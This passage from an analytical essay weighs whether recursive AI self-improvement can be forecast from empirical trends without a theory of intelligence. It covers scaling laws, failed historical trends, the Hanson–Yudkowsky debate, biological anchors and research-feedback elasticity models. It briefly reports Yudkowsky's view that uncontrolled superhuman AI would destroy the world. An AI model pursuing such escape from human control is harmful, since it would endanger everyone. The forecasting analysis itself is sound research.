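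The second explanation has better evidence. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* applies Hoffmann's formula to small models, leaves embedding parameters out of the count, and gets roughly Kaplan's result. In the paper's experiments with tiny models, changing whether embeddings were counted was enough to produce either result, but changing the token budgets and learning schedules was not. Kaplan and colleagues had left embeddings out because this gave cleaner curves, which was true within the range they studied.

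The correction came from better measurements and didn't require a theory of why the loss follows a power law. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) later partly reconstructed Hoffmann's data and disputed the confidence intervals.

### Whether the laws still hold

The basic pattern still held in tests in 2026. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that for standard language models, trained for comparison with a newer kind, both loss and the best model size followed approximate power laws over the range of compute tested.

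It is harder to know how far to extrapolate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes the law with a floor,

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

where L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and calls it a local empirical model and not a universal theorem. Compare Kaplan's formula, which has no floor, with 1.7 + 0.96 × C^(−0.12), which has one at 1.7. Between 0.01 and 1 petaflop-day, the two never differ by more than 0.03. Kaplan and colleagues report that the loss varies by about 0.05 from one training run to the next, so someone with a few measurements in that range couldn't tell the formulas apart. At 10,000 petaflop-days one gives 1.68 and the other 2.02.

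This happens with real data too. In one comparison in *Skaling* (2026), Hoffmann's type of formula accounted for 99.5% of the variation in loss, but its errors were about three times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it. When the formula was fitted to fewer of the same runs, they were about four times as large. A new formula often extrapolated better, though not in every test. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that a formula will forecast well, and the hindcasts in the last section show a better way to check.

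### Explanations of the exponents

A theory that predicted the exponent of a scaling law could help a forecaster judge when to trust the law. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, write that no earlier theory could predict the exponent for any modern language model trained on natural text. They offer one that does so when data is the limiting factor. It uses two measurable properties of language: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades as they get further apart, and how much easier the next token is to predict when the model can use more of the preceding text.

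A simplified version with made-up numbers shows how these can produce a power law. Suppose the correlation between tokens is inversely proportional to the distance between them. With 100 times as much data, random noise falls by a factor of 10, so a model can detect correlations between tokens 10 times as far apart. If each tenfold increase in usable context cuts the avoidable part of the loss by 37%, then so does each hundredfold increase in data, which is a power law with an exponent of 0.1.

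Cagnetta and colleagues' formula has no adjustable parameters, and they report a remarkable match with models trained on children's stories and on Wikipedia articles. This is an advance, but both datasets are small by current standards, and the theory doesn't cover limits on model size or compute.

Other theories conflict with one another. *Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws* (Bi and Calhoun, 2025) derives an exponent of 2s/(2s + 1/β), where 1/β measures how redundant the data are and s, in formulas of this kind, describes how smooth the pattern to be learned is. When s is 1, raising 1/β from 1 to 8 lowers the exponent from 0.67 to 0.2, so progress depends heavily on the data. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) instead proposes, as a hypothesis that still needs full verification, that generic mechanisms fix the exponents and that changes to the data or the design affect only the coefficients,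 such as A in the formula above.

In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained networks to predict random walks on graphs. They found scaling laws even when the correlations in the data had no power-law structure, which counts against the common idea that scaling laws come from power laws in the data. But the exponents changed steadily when they trained networks on simpler and simpler versions of natural language, which casts some doubt on the view that exponents are fixed.

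*A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) derives exponents of one half for both model size and data and calls them consistent with Kaplan's experiments. That claim is hard to accept because Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.076 and 0.095. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) raises a more basic doubt, warning that the power-law form may itself be an artefact of how researchers fit the curves.

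The dispute about exponents matters for forecasts of self-improvement. A new training method that improves only the coefficient saves the same share of compute at every scale, but one that raises the exponent saves a larger share as scale grows. Suppose a method raises the exponent from 0.05 to 0.06. At 100 times the scale where the old and new methods are equally good, the old method would need 2.5 times as much compute to match the new one, and at 100 million times that scale it would need 40 times as much. A forecaster estimating how much AI systems could gain by inventing better methods would want to know which kind of improvement is possible, and past trends may not settle it.

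### From loss to abilities

Forecasts of recursive self-improvement are about what AI systems can do, which loss measures only indirectly. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement in loss might hide seemingly abrupt changes in ability.

Suppose that a task takes 20 steps and a model must get every one right. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes the task about 1% of the time. At 90% per step, it completes the task 12% of the time, at 95%, 36%, and at 99%, 82%. Someone who recorded only completed tasks would see almost nothing for a long time and then rapid progress, although the model's accuracy on each step had been improving all along.

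Scoring individual steps would fix the problem in this example, but it doesn't always help. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews evidence that a careful choice of measure removes some but not all of the irregularity, and that on some tasks performance gets worse with scale, or gets worse and then better. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data on how well loss predicts performance on particular tasks. They found that a linear scaling law fit closely in only 39% of cases, and that seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could change the trend completely.

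The link is much stronger under controlled conditions. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues in which loss corresponded to ability even when scale and network design changed, as long as the training data stayed the same. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that task accuracy often follows a simple power law in compute when researchers control the setting.

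However, companies don't keep these things fixed. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) points out that different mixtures of training data can lead to different task performance for the same compute. Developers also train models further after the main run, for example to follow instructions, and *Prescriptive Scaling* notes that this can shift performance substantially without changing the main run's compute.

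This looks like the case in premise 2b, where a regularity fails when the conditions behind it change. But researchers identified the important conditions by experiment, without a theory of general intelligence. A forecaster who knows that the link depends on the training data can check whether the data have changed, and widen her error bars if they have. She can also extrapolate from measured abilities instead of from loss.

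### The trends that people forget

Steam engines, aeroplanes and language models are famous because they worked. Suppose inventors attempt 100 technologies without a theory and 10 succeed. If historians remember nine of the successes and nine of the 90 failures, half of the remembered attempts succeeded, although only 10% of all attempts did.

Even if historians have forgotten many failures, one success refutes the claim that nobody can build a complex machine before understanding it. But a list of successes can't show how often such attempts work, or how often a trend continues.

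Vehicle speed is a good example of a trend that stopped. The rocket engineer G. Harry Stine described the trend in *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* in 1961. Each kind of vehicle eventually stopped getting faster, but a faster kind always replaced it, from horses to trains, aeroplanes and rockets. By Stine's account, Air Force officers plotted this curve in 1953 and correctly predicted that something would reach orbital speed in late 1957. Stine expected people to reach that speed in 1961, and they did.

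Stine extended a curve of the speed of vehicles carrying people, which bent upwards even on a logarithmic scale, and concluded that they would reach near-infinite speed by 1982. He admitted he had no idea how this would happen, but thought the date might be too conservative. By the same method, he concluded that anyone born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents. His speed curve has the same mathematical shape as an intelligence explosion in the strict sense, and *PREDICTION*, a later critique, finds many of the ideas behind the technological singularity already present in his essay.

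Aircraft speeds rose quickly for a while and then levelled off. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*, the record grew by an average of 16 miles per hour a year until the mid-1950s and then by 129 a year until 1965. In July 1976 an SR-71 spy plane reached 2,193 miles per hour, which was still the record for a piloted jet 40 years later, according to Air & Space's *The Fastest Jet Flight in History*. If the record had kept growing by 129 a year, it would have passed 7,000 by then. The Technium's *Plateau of Progress* describes a similar plateau for all kinds of human vehicles, after about two centuries of steady growth.

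Theory could have helped here. Einstein's special relativity had ruled out speeds above that of light in 1905, which was enough to refute Stine's forecast, though far too high a ceiling to explain why aircraft stopped where they did. A more useful calculation concerns heat. Air that a fast aircraft brings to a stop against its surface reaches a temperature of about

T = 217 × (1 + 0.2 M²)

degrees above absolute zero at high altitude, where M is the speed as a multiple of the speed of sound. At 3.3 times the speed of sound, this is a little over 400°C, too hot for ordinary aluminium. At 6 times it is about 1,500°C, around the melting point of steel. An engineer in 1961 could have worked out that each further increase would be much harder to sustain. She would still have had to guess how much governments would pay for speed once satellites and missiles could do much of the same work.

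The record of failed sceptics is just as biased. People still quote Newcomb's 1901 verdict on flying machines, which Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* recalled in 1911 while celebrating a long flight. Hardly anyone remembers that in the same article he correctly dismissed an attempt, funded by Congress, to make it rain over Texas by exploding dynamite in the sky.

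## Whether self-improvement invalidates past trends

Premise 2b is that a past trend stops being good evidence once the process behind it changes. Economists learned this from the Phillips curve, a pattern in which unemployment had been low in years when inflation was high. For a while, it seemed that a government could lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. Then, in the 1970s, the United States had high inflation and high unemployment at the same time.

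The pattern had depended on the inflation people expected. Suppose unemployment is 6%, and workers and firms agree on wages expecting prices to rise by 2% a year. If the central bank lets inflation rise to 6%, firms sell at higher prices while paying the old wages, so they hire more people and unemployment falls to 4%. In the next pay talks, workers ask for wages that keep up with 6% inflation. The extra hiring is no longer profitable, and unemployment returns to 6% while inflation stays at 6%. An economist who had fitted a curve to the earlier years would have expected unemployment to stay at 4%.

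According to the Lucas critique, which Robert Lucas published in 1976, predicting the effect of a new policy requires a model built from things the policy doesn't change, such as people's preferences and the available technology. The Phillips curve, which relates inflation to unemployment, is an example. As Yudkowsky explains in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), economists had observed the curve while the Federal Reserve was trying to moderate inflation, and it shifted when the Federal Reserve stopped trying.

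The breakdown of the Phillips curve is good evidence that trends can fail when their causes change, but weaker evidence that forecasting self-improvement requires a theory of general intelligence. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps warned in the late 1960s that the curve would shift once people expected inflation. To predict this, they needed an idea about expectations and wages, but not a theory of how brains form expectations.

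### Hanson's growth modes

Yudkowsky used the Lucas critique against the economist Robin Hanson. The two had debated the intelligence explosion at length in late 2008, and much of their disagreement was about which kinds of evidence to trust.

Hanson prefers what psychologists call the outside view, which means forecasting from similar past cases. People predict when they'll finish their Christmas shopping better by recalling when they finished last year than by imagining each errand, which makes them too optimistic. Hanson therefore looked at the whole history of growth and counted perhaps four occasions when a much faster kind of growth began: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. From these he estimated that another transition might already be overdue, that it would take a few years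 at most, and that the economy would then double every week to every month. The world economy was doubling about every 15 years, so even monthly doubling would be about 180 times as fast.

Hanson also distrusted more elaborate theories because theories are very easy to invent. He argued that we should test them on familiar matters, where there is plenty of data, before applying them to the distant future. This is sensible advice, but four transitions give only three intervals from which to judge when the next is due, and Yudkowsky reasonably complained that Hanson's doubling times were more precise than such evidence allows.

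Yudkowsky also complained that everyone who takes the outside view seems to pick a different set of past cases. Kurzweil picked Moore's law. So did CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, after ruling out growth faster than exponential. A participant in an online discussion picked "beliefs in coming of a new world", which have a success rate of 0%. Depending on the cases picked, the forecast is an economy that doubles every week, steady exponential growth or no transformation, and the outside view includes no rule for choosing among them.

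The mechanism Hanson had in mind was scanning human brains and running them as software, so that anyone who bought more computers could have more skilled workers almost at once. Yudkowsky thought this left out the most important effects. In his informal ranking, extra minds help least, larger or faster minds help more, and better-designed minds help most. A hundred people can't do in one year what ten people do in ten, and no number of chimpanzees can do the intellectual work of a human. In response to a draft, Hanson said that leaving these effects out of a formal model didn't mean he thought they were negligible.

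Hanson based his estimates on a process that might not continue. Yudkowsky argued that it wouldn't and concluded that the estimates were too low, but he conceded that his own model made only "vague qualitative predictions", and he had no numbers to replace Hanson's.

### Researchers who run on their own chips

Yudkowsky's clearest example is Moore's law. He once asked Kurzweil why his graph of computing power kept rising at the same pace after the point where a $1,000 computer would be a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil answered that such machines were what would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought this had cause and effect backwards, because engineers produce Moore's law, so faster engineers should speed it up.

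He then worked out what a naive forecaster should say. Suppose that researchers who think at a constant speed double the speed of computers every 18 months, and that researchers now run on those computers. The first doubling takes 18 months. After that they think twice as fast, so the next takes 9 months, the one after that 4.5, and so on:

18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36 months

Computers would become infinitely fast after three years, which is an intelligence explosion in the strict sense, at least as far as speed goes. If the researchers moved to better chips continuously, instead of waiting for each doubling, their speed s would follow

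ds/dt = (ln 2 / 18) × s²

with t in months, and it would take only about 26 months to become infinite.

Yudkowsky concludes only that the new trend would be much faster than the old one, not that the 36-month figure is accurate. Even this weaker conclusion depends on assumptions, which we can vary to see how much they matter.

One assumption is that every doubling takes the same amount of thinking. If each takes more than the last, the researchers' extra speed has to make up for it:

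| Thinking needed for each doubling | Months taken by the first four doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the last | 18, 9, 4.5, 2.3 | Infinite after 36 months |
| 1.5 times the last | 18, 13.5, 10.1, 7.6 | Infinite after 72 months |
| Twice the last | 18, 18, 18, 18 | Moore's law continues unchanged |
| Three times the last | 18, 27, 40.5, 60.8 | Growth slows down |

Kurzweil's answer corresponds to the row where the thinking doubles each time. He suggested on the spot that chips might get harder to improve at the same rate as machines got better at improving them. It would be quite a coincidence if the thinking exactly doubled each time, and the history of chips suggests that it grew by less. According to Yudkowsky, Intel put exponentially more money and researcher-hours into each generation of chips. But he says this investment doubled more slowly than the chips' computing power,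 and cites Carl Shulman's observation that Intel does not employ 343 million people.

Hoffman, in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, gives a more general formula:

dI/dt = A × I^α

where I is the system's intelligence, treated as a single number, and A is a constant. Growth is exponential if α is 1, slower if α is lower, and infinite in finite time if α is higher. If we let I stand for the researchers' speed, the four rows of the table have an α of 2, about 1.4, 1 and about 0.4. Hoffman warns against reading a high α off Moore's law, because the chip industry kept increasing the resources it put in. This is the same problem as with the solar panels, where production and time had grown together.

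The thought experiment also assumes that research consists entirely of thinking. Suppose instead that the first doubling takes 15 months of thinking and 3 months of building and testing, and that the 3 months never get shorter. The doublings then take 18 months, 10.5, 6.8, 4.9 and so on, approaching 3 months, so speed never becomes infinite. After three years there have been three doublings instead of the two that Moore's law would give, and after ten years there have been 30 instead of fewer than seven.

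A fixed delay therefore rules out a strict explosion, but a very large acceleration is still possible if the delay is short. If building and testing took 9 of the original 18 months, progress could become at most twice as fast.

Yudkowsky uses an extreme case to argue that the speed of thought matters. Minds running a million times as fast as ours would get through a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and the time from the birth of Socrates to the death of Alan Turing in about 21 hours. It would be strange if they still needed 18 months to design the next computer. But they might well need months to build it, and Yudkowsky acknowledges that the million-fold figure applies only to thinking that doesn't have to wait for the outside world.

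So premise 2b is right about this case. Moore's law, stated in calendar time, would probably fail if the researchers ran on the chips. But a forecaster could try to replace that trend by estimating how much more work each doubling takes than the last and how long the unavoidable delays are. She could make both estimates while people still did the research, and neither requires a mechanistic account of intelligence.

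AI systems that think better, instead of just faster, would be harder for a forecaster to handle. A month of their work might be worth a year of a human researcher's, or might achieve something that no number of human researchers could. She could compare existing systems with people by giving both the same research problems. For much better systems she would have to extrapolate, and a theory of general intelligence would help her do that.

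### The biological anchors dispute

The argument resumed in 2020 with a much more detailed forecast. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, had asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra to estimate when someone would develop transformative AI, which roughly means AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her method became known as biological anchors. She first estimated how much computation training such a system would take, using comparisons such as the computing power of the human brain or all the computation in animals' brains during evolution. She then projected how much computation a project could afford each year, given falling prices, rising budgets and better algorithms. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

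Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) begins with an earlier example of this kind of reasoning. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain performs about 10 trillion operations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010 and strong AI to arrive with them. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but strong AI did not arrive with them.

Yudkowsky argues that when AGI arrives depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec could graph only the first. Yudkowsky also argues that an early AI would use computation so differently from a brain that matching the brain's operations per second means as little as matching its power consumption of 20 watts. He thinks we can predict that AGI will come eventually,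 since brains show that the problem has a solution and people keep working on it, but not when, just as someone might have foreseen a global pandemic without knowing it would begin in November 2019.

Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, answered that the report served mainly to set a rough latest date. He had already made this point in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, where he accepted most of the specific criticisms he had heard of the method. His *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* argues that if training a brain-sized network by brute force would work, somebody will probably have built transformative AI by the time anybody can afford that training. Better ideas could offer a cheaper route, which would only bring the date forward.

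This requires much less theory than a precise date does, but it still depends on the brute-force route working. Yudkowsky thought it probably wouldn't work, and Karnofsky thought something close to it probably would. Karnofsky also had a reasonable answer about the 20 watts. He would take a forecast based on power consumption seriously if AI systems had steadily improved as they used more power, as they had when they used more computation. An empirical regularity that nobody had fully explained gave him a reason to compare computation rather than watts.

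### What went wrong with the forecast

By 2026 there was enough data to evaluate the method. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that Cotra was right that progress would come largely from more computation, and that her projections of spending and prices were fairly close. But her median date now looks much too late. She had expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, while measurements for 2020 to 2025, combined with companies' plans, gave 10.7.

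The difference between the two rates matters a great deal when the required increase in compute is large. If transformative AI needed a trillion times the effective compute available in 2020, reaching that level would take about 22 years at the first rate and about 12 at the second.

Most of the error came from Cotra's assumption that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, when the measured figure was about 200%. Her main source was a paper on image recognition, where the computation needed for a fixed result had halved every 16 months, a gain of about 68% a year. She lowered that figure because she thought researchers might improve more slowly at training a transformative system than at a narrow task with a clear score. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks, where there is more left to gain, than on easy ones. Cotra had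 said that her estimate of algorithmic progress was the part of the model she had spent the least time on.

The forecast was wrong because it relied on a badly measured trend. Astral Codex Ten judges that recursive self-improvement had barely begun to have effects, so the case is weak evidence about what happens when AI systems take over the research. It does show that a forecaster can be badly wrong even before that happens. Correcting the measurements changed the forecast at least as much as adding self-improvement did. Tom Davidson added recursive self-improvement to the model in 2023, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025, John Crox put the newer measurements into Davidson's version, which moved the median to 2030.

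Yudkowsky deserves some credit for attacking the number that turned out to be wrong. He pointed out that if algorithms had been improving as slowly as the report assumed, someone with 2006 methods and about 50 times as much computing power should have been able to match the AI systems of 2021, which he thought absurd. His objection was good, and he made it by checking the model against the past, without using a theory of intelligence.

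His own guesses did less well. He suspected that enlarging a model with GPT-3's design would stop improving it not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he expected of GPT-4. He also expected new methods to overtake the ones in the report. Astral Codex Ten finds no paradigm change by 2026 and concludes that the scaling laws have mostly held. But the guess about GPT-3's design hasn't been tested cleanly, because developers have changed how they train models as well as making them larger.

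### Whether a deep theory makes early predictions

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky argues that people whose models are good enough to tell them when AGI will come should also be able to make "bold predictions about the nearer-term future". He himself declines to name a median year, though he admits that he behaves like someone whose median is well before 2050. He is far more confident that AI systems will become much more capable than people and, unless someone solves the problem of controlling them, destroy the world.

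One can consistently forecast an outcome without forecasting its date. Carnot could say that no steam engine would pass a certain efficiency without knowing how fast engines would improve. But his theory gave a specific limit for every engine, and a single engine that exceeded its limit would have refuted him. Yudkowsky's theory is harder to refute. In 2013 he expected a self-improving AI either to get stuck without outside help or to break through into very fast growth, with only a narrow zone between the two. He noted correctly that AI systems were getting stuck, but a sceptic who expected no intelligence explosion would have predicted the same thing. He also thought the AI could take anything from seconds to years to become superintelligent.

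He does offer evidence that each improvement won't be much harder than the last. Human brains evolved without any sign of sharply diminishing returns. It didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He argues that intelligent designers should do better than evolution, which made this progress without foresight.

The evolutionary trend is a reason to doubt that progress must stop near the human level, but using it to predict the speed of progress is open to the Lucas critique. Natural selection produced the trend, and going from natural selection to engineering is a greater change of process than going from human engineers to AI systems. Yudkowsky himself says that the difficulty curves for evolution, human engineers and AI engineers are almost certainly different.

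Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, challenged Yudkowsky on this in the autumn of 2021. MIRI (2021) published the transcript, which begins with Yudkowsky's comments on Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano expects powerful AI to arrive more smoothly. He argues that before anyone builds an AI that could double the world's output in one year, someone will have built a slightly worse one that doubles it in four years. Yudkowsky thinks the most important changes may come too abruptly for that.

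Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding anything to bet on. Their views differ most about the period just before and after AI becomes transformative, when it may be too late for a bet to settle anything. The one test they found in related discussions was whether an AI system would reach the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that standard in July 2025.

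At those figures the result favours Yudkowsky by two to one. A single toss that lands heads favours a two-headed coin over a fair one by the same ratio. Both men had thought the event unlikely, and someone could have predicted it from the pace of progress without any view about self-improvement.

Yudkowsky's longer record is mixed. He says that in his debate with Hanson he argued that AI methods could work across many fields with little manual tailoring to each, and that systems such as AlphaGo and GPT-3 went further in this direction than he had expected. This is a success for the theory, but he had a different kind of system in mind. According to *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, his top guess before deep learning was a seed AI that understood its own source code. *DL towards the unaligned Recursive Self-Optimization attractor* (2021) is more favorable and credits a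 2008 essay of his with getting the gist right, even though he didn't foresee that neural networks would become the dominant approach.

Friedman and Phelps had also predicted only a direction, but the next few years could have refuted their prediction and instead bore it out. Yudkowsky's argument that faster or better researchers would speed up progress is plausible for similar reasons. His further claim that the result would be an extremely rapid explosion has not passed a comparable test. If we distrust a trend because its causes may change, we should be at least as careful with an untested theory of what those causes will do.

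### When the change is gradual

The Phillips curve broke down gradually. In 1965, American inflation was about 1.6% and unemployment was about 4.5%. By 1970, inflation was close to 6% and unemployment was about 5%, though according to the curve it should have been lower. An economist who kept comparing the curve with new data could have seen that something was wrong well before the worst years.

AI forecasters may be in a similar position, because the change in who does the research is also a matter of degree. Trends such as Moore's law have long included some feedback, with computers helping engineers design better ones. By 2013 the largest processors had more than two billion transistors, and Yudkowsky observes that engineers could no longer design them without computers.

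A forecaster still has to extrapolate the right quantity. Suppose AI research consists of 100 tasks that take people equally long and must be done one after another, and that each year AI systems take over ten more of them and do them almost instantly. After three years, research would go about 1.4 times as fast as at the start. A forecaster who extrapolated that growth rate would expect it to go about 2.9 times as fast after nine years. It would actually go about ten times as fast, because AI systems would have taken over 90 tasks and only the other ten would still take significant time.

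She would do better to plot the time the whole sequence takes. That time falls from 100% to 90%, 80% and 70% of the original, and a straight line through those points correctly gives 10% after nine years. Fermi's team did the same by tracking the inverse of the neutron count. To choose the right graph, she has to know that the remaining human work limits the pace, but not how the AI systems do their share.

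AI systems will probably take over the easier research tasks first, so the trend in AI progress may flatten as the remaining tasks prove harder to automate. The trend could also steepen if each generation of AI systems is much better at research than the last. New measurements would reveal either change if it lasted long enough for someone to take them.

This method would fail if the change were as abrupt as Yudkowsky fears. In 2021 he advised people to plan on no more than two years' warning, and perhaps less. Annual measurements of AI systems' share of research would give a forecaster only two readings in that time, while monthly measurements would give her 24. AI companies have the best data for this, and some, including Anthropic, have begun to publish it, but outsiders can follow the change only as quickly as the companies report it.

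## Forecast models that leave intelligence unexplained

Economists who model recursive self-improvement mostly do without a theory of intelligence. They describe AI research with a few elasticities, such as how much more research gets done when AI systems improve, and calculate whether the feedback is strong enough to keep speeding up progress. If researchers can measure these elasticities, and the elasticities stay roughly stable as AI systems take over more of the work, such a model answers premise 2b without a mechanistic account of intelligence.

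### From Jones's model to a feedback loop

Cunningham and colleagues start from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain innovation in general. Applied to AI, it makes algorithmic efficiency, A, improve at the rate

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

where L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ is below 1 if people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

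If λ and β are both 1, a fixed staff adds the same amount to A every year. So if the first doubling of efficiency takes one year, the second takes two and the third takes four. To double efficiency every year, a company would have to double its staff every year.

Efficiency (A) shows self-sustaining acceleration if its growth rate rises as A rises while outside inputs stay fixed. In Jones's model, this happens only if a 1% increase in A raises dA/dt by more than 1%, which would mean that ideas get easier to find. In traditional industries from farming to semiconductors, the resulting increase in dA/dt is well below 1%.

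Cunningham and colleagues then add AI capabilities, C, which depend on algorithmic efficiency and training compute. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help to find better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of the elasticities along it, so the condition for self-sustaining acceleration becomes

ε(dA/dt, A) + ε(dA/dt, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

where ε(y, x) is the elasticity of y with respect to x. The left side is the total elasticity, which counts every route by which a rise in efficiency affects further progress. If it equals 1, efficiency grows exponentially, and if it is lower, growth slows down.

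To apply data about human researchers to AI systems, Cunningham and colleagues combine people, AI systems and the compute for experiments into a single quantity, research effort, R. The condition then becomes

(return to research) × ε(R, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

and the product on the left is the strength of the loop. The return to research is λ/β in Jones's notation. With R in place of L, efficiency grows at the rate R^λ × A^(−β), which stays constant only if λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A. So λ/β is the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R, and a forecaster can estimate it from history.

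### Nine percent against fifteen

Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency tripled each year. Staff numbers and computing power for experiments also roughly tripled each year, so they put the return to research at 1.

They measure capabilities, C, as the exponential of the ECI, so each additional point multiplies C by the same factor. In Epoch AI's data, doubling training compute raises a model's ECI by about 4.5 points, which makes the elasticity of C with respect to compute about 6.5. They assume that a gain in efficiency has the same effect as an equal gain in compute.

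The loop therefore sustains itself if the remaining elasticity, ε(R, C), is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

No study has measured this elasticity directly, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. There was then no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9% per point, below the threshold.

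These figures imply a loop strength of (ln 4 / 16) × 6.5, or about 0.56. Dividing the rounded percentages, 9 by 15, gives a similar result of 0.6.

In the simple case where λ and β are both 1, doubling efficiency raises the ECI by 4.5 points and research effort by about 48%. The next doubling requires twice as much work, so it takes about 35% longer. If the first doubling took 12 months, the next three would take about 16, 22 and 30 months.

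A loop below the threshold can still make efficiency grow much faster. If outside research effort keeps growing at a steady rate while training compute stays fixed, each 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further 0.56%, which leads to another 0.31%, and so on. The sum is 1/(1 − 0.56), the formula that Fermi's team used for neutrons, so efficiency eventually grows about 2.3 times as fast as it would without the loop. At a strength of 0.9, it would grow ten times as fast.

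The verdict also depends on inputs that nobody knows well. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of efficiency growth that run from 2.5-fold a year, for the first stage of training at the largest scale, to 10-fold for the whole process. They also think that the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and a METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Here is the loop strength for several combinations, with research inputs still tripling each year:

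| Efficiency growth per year | Productivity gain over 16 ECI points | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4-fold | 0.56 |
| 3-fold | 2-fold | 0.28 |
| 2.5-fold | 4-fold | 0.47 |
| 10-fold | 2-fold | 0.59 |
| 10-fold | 4-fold | 1.18 |

An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the gain rose steadily from zero and averaged 9%, the latest point would be worth about 19%, and the loop would already be strong enough. If productivity had only doubled, the latest point would be worth about 9%. So the calculation is weak evidence that the threshold is still ahead, and it doesn't suggest that the threshold is far off.

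### The hardest term

The elasticity of research effort with respect to capabilities is the hardest of the three terms to measure. Cunningham and colleagues write that measuring it requires a scientific understanding of AI capabilities and how they contribute to research, and that this science "is in its infancy". A critic could fairly take this as support for the view that forecasts of recursive self-improvement require a theory of general intelligence.

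They suggest using spending to get around the problem. Suppose the amount of AI labour is K × C^γ, where K is the inference compute (the compute for running trained models) that a company devotes to research. The exponent γ measures how much quantity a gain in quality is worth. If companies divide their budgets efficiently, the elasticity equals γ times the share of research spending that goes on inference. Older estimates of γ range from 0.15 to 0.3.

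If γ is 0.3, the loop would reach the threshold only if companies spent just over half of their research budgets on running AI systems. If γ is 0.15, even spending the whole budget this way would fall slightly short. The same method casts doubt on the estimate of 9%, which would require a share between 29% and 58%. There is almost no public data on how much companies spend this way, but Cunningham and colleagues think the share is probably still low compared with spending on staff and experiments. If they are right, either the engineers overstate how much Claude helps them or γ is now higher than the older estimates. The share may not stay low, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

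Another problem with the exponent γ is that it implies enough copies of a weak AI system can replace a strong one. In a model with a single quantity of research labour, some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible.

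His own model divides research into tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI systems can do at all, and efficiency is how much work they do on those tasks per unit of inference compute. Acceleration requires both to improve fast enough, because the tasks that still need people limit the overall pace if only efficiency improves, and a fixed supply of compute has to cover more and more tasks if only capability does.

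Tadepalli measures capability with METR's time horizons. He assumes that a model can do every research task up to a certain length, measured by how long a human expert would take, and none beyond it. He then estimates how work is spread across tasks of different lengths. In his baseline, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people, so the human share might fall from 50% to 20% and then to 8%.

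The returns to capability progress and efficiency progress must each exceed 1. The central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, both with wide error bars. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. He warns that the 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. It depends on the ranges he chose, and the model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments.

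This result is consistent with the loop strength of 0.56, because Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback has been recently, while Tadepalli works out what would eventually happen if current rates of automation continued. Uncertainty about one input, efficiency growth, accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in his verdict, and better measurements could reduce it without a theory of intelligence.

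### Whether labour can replace experiments

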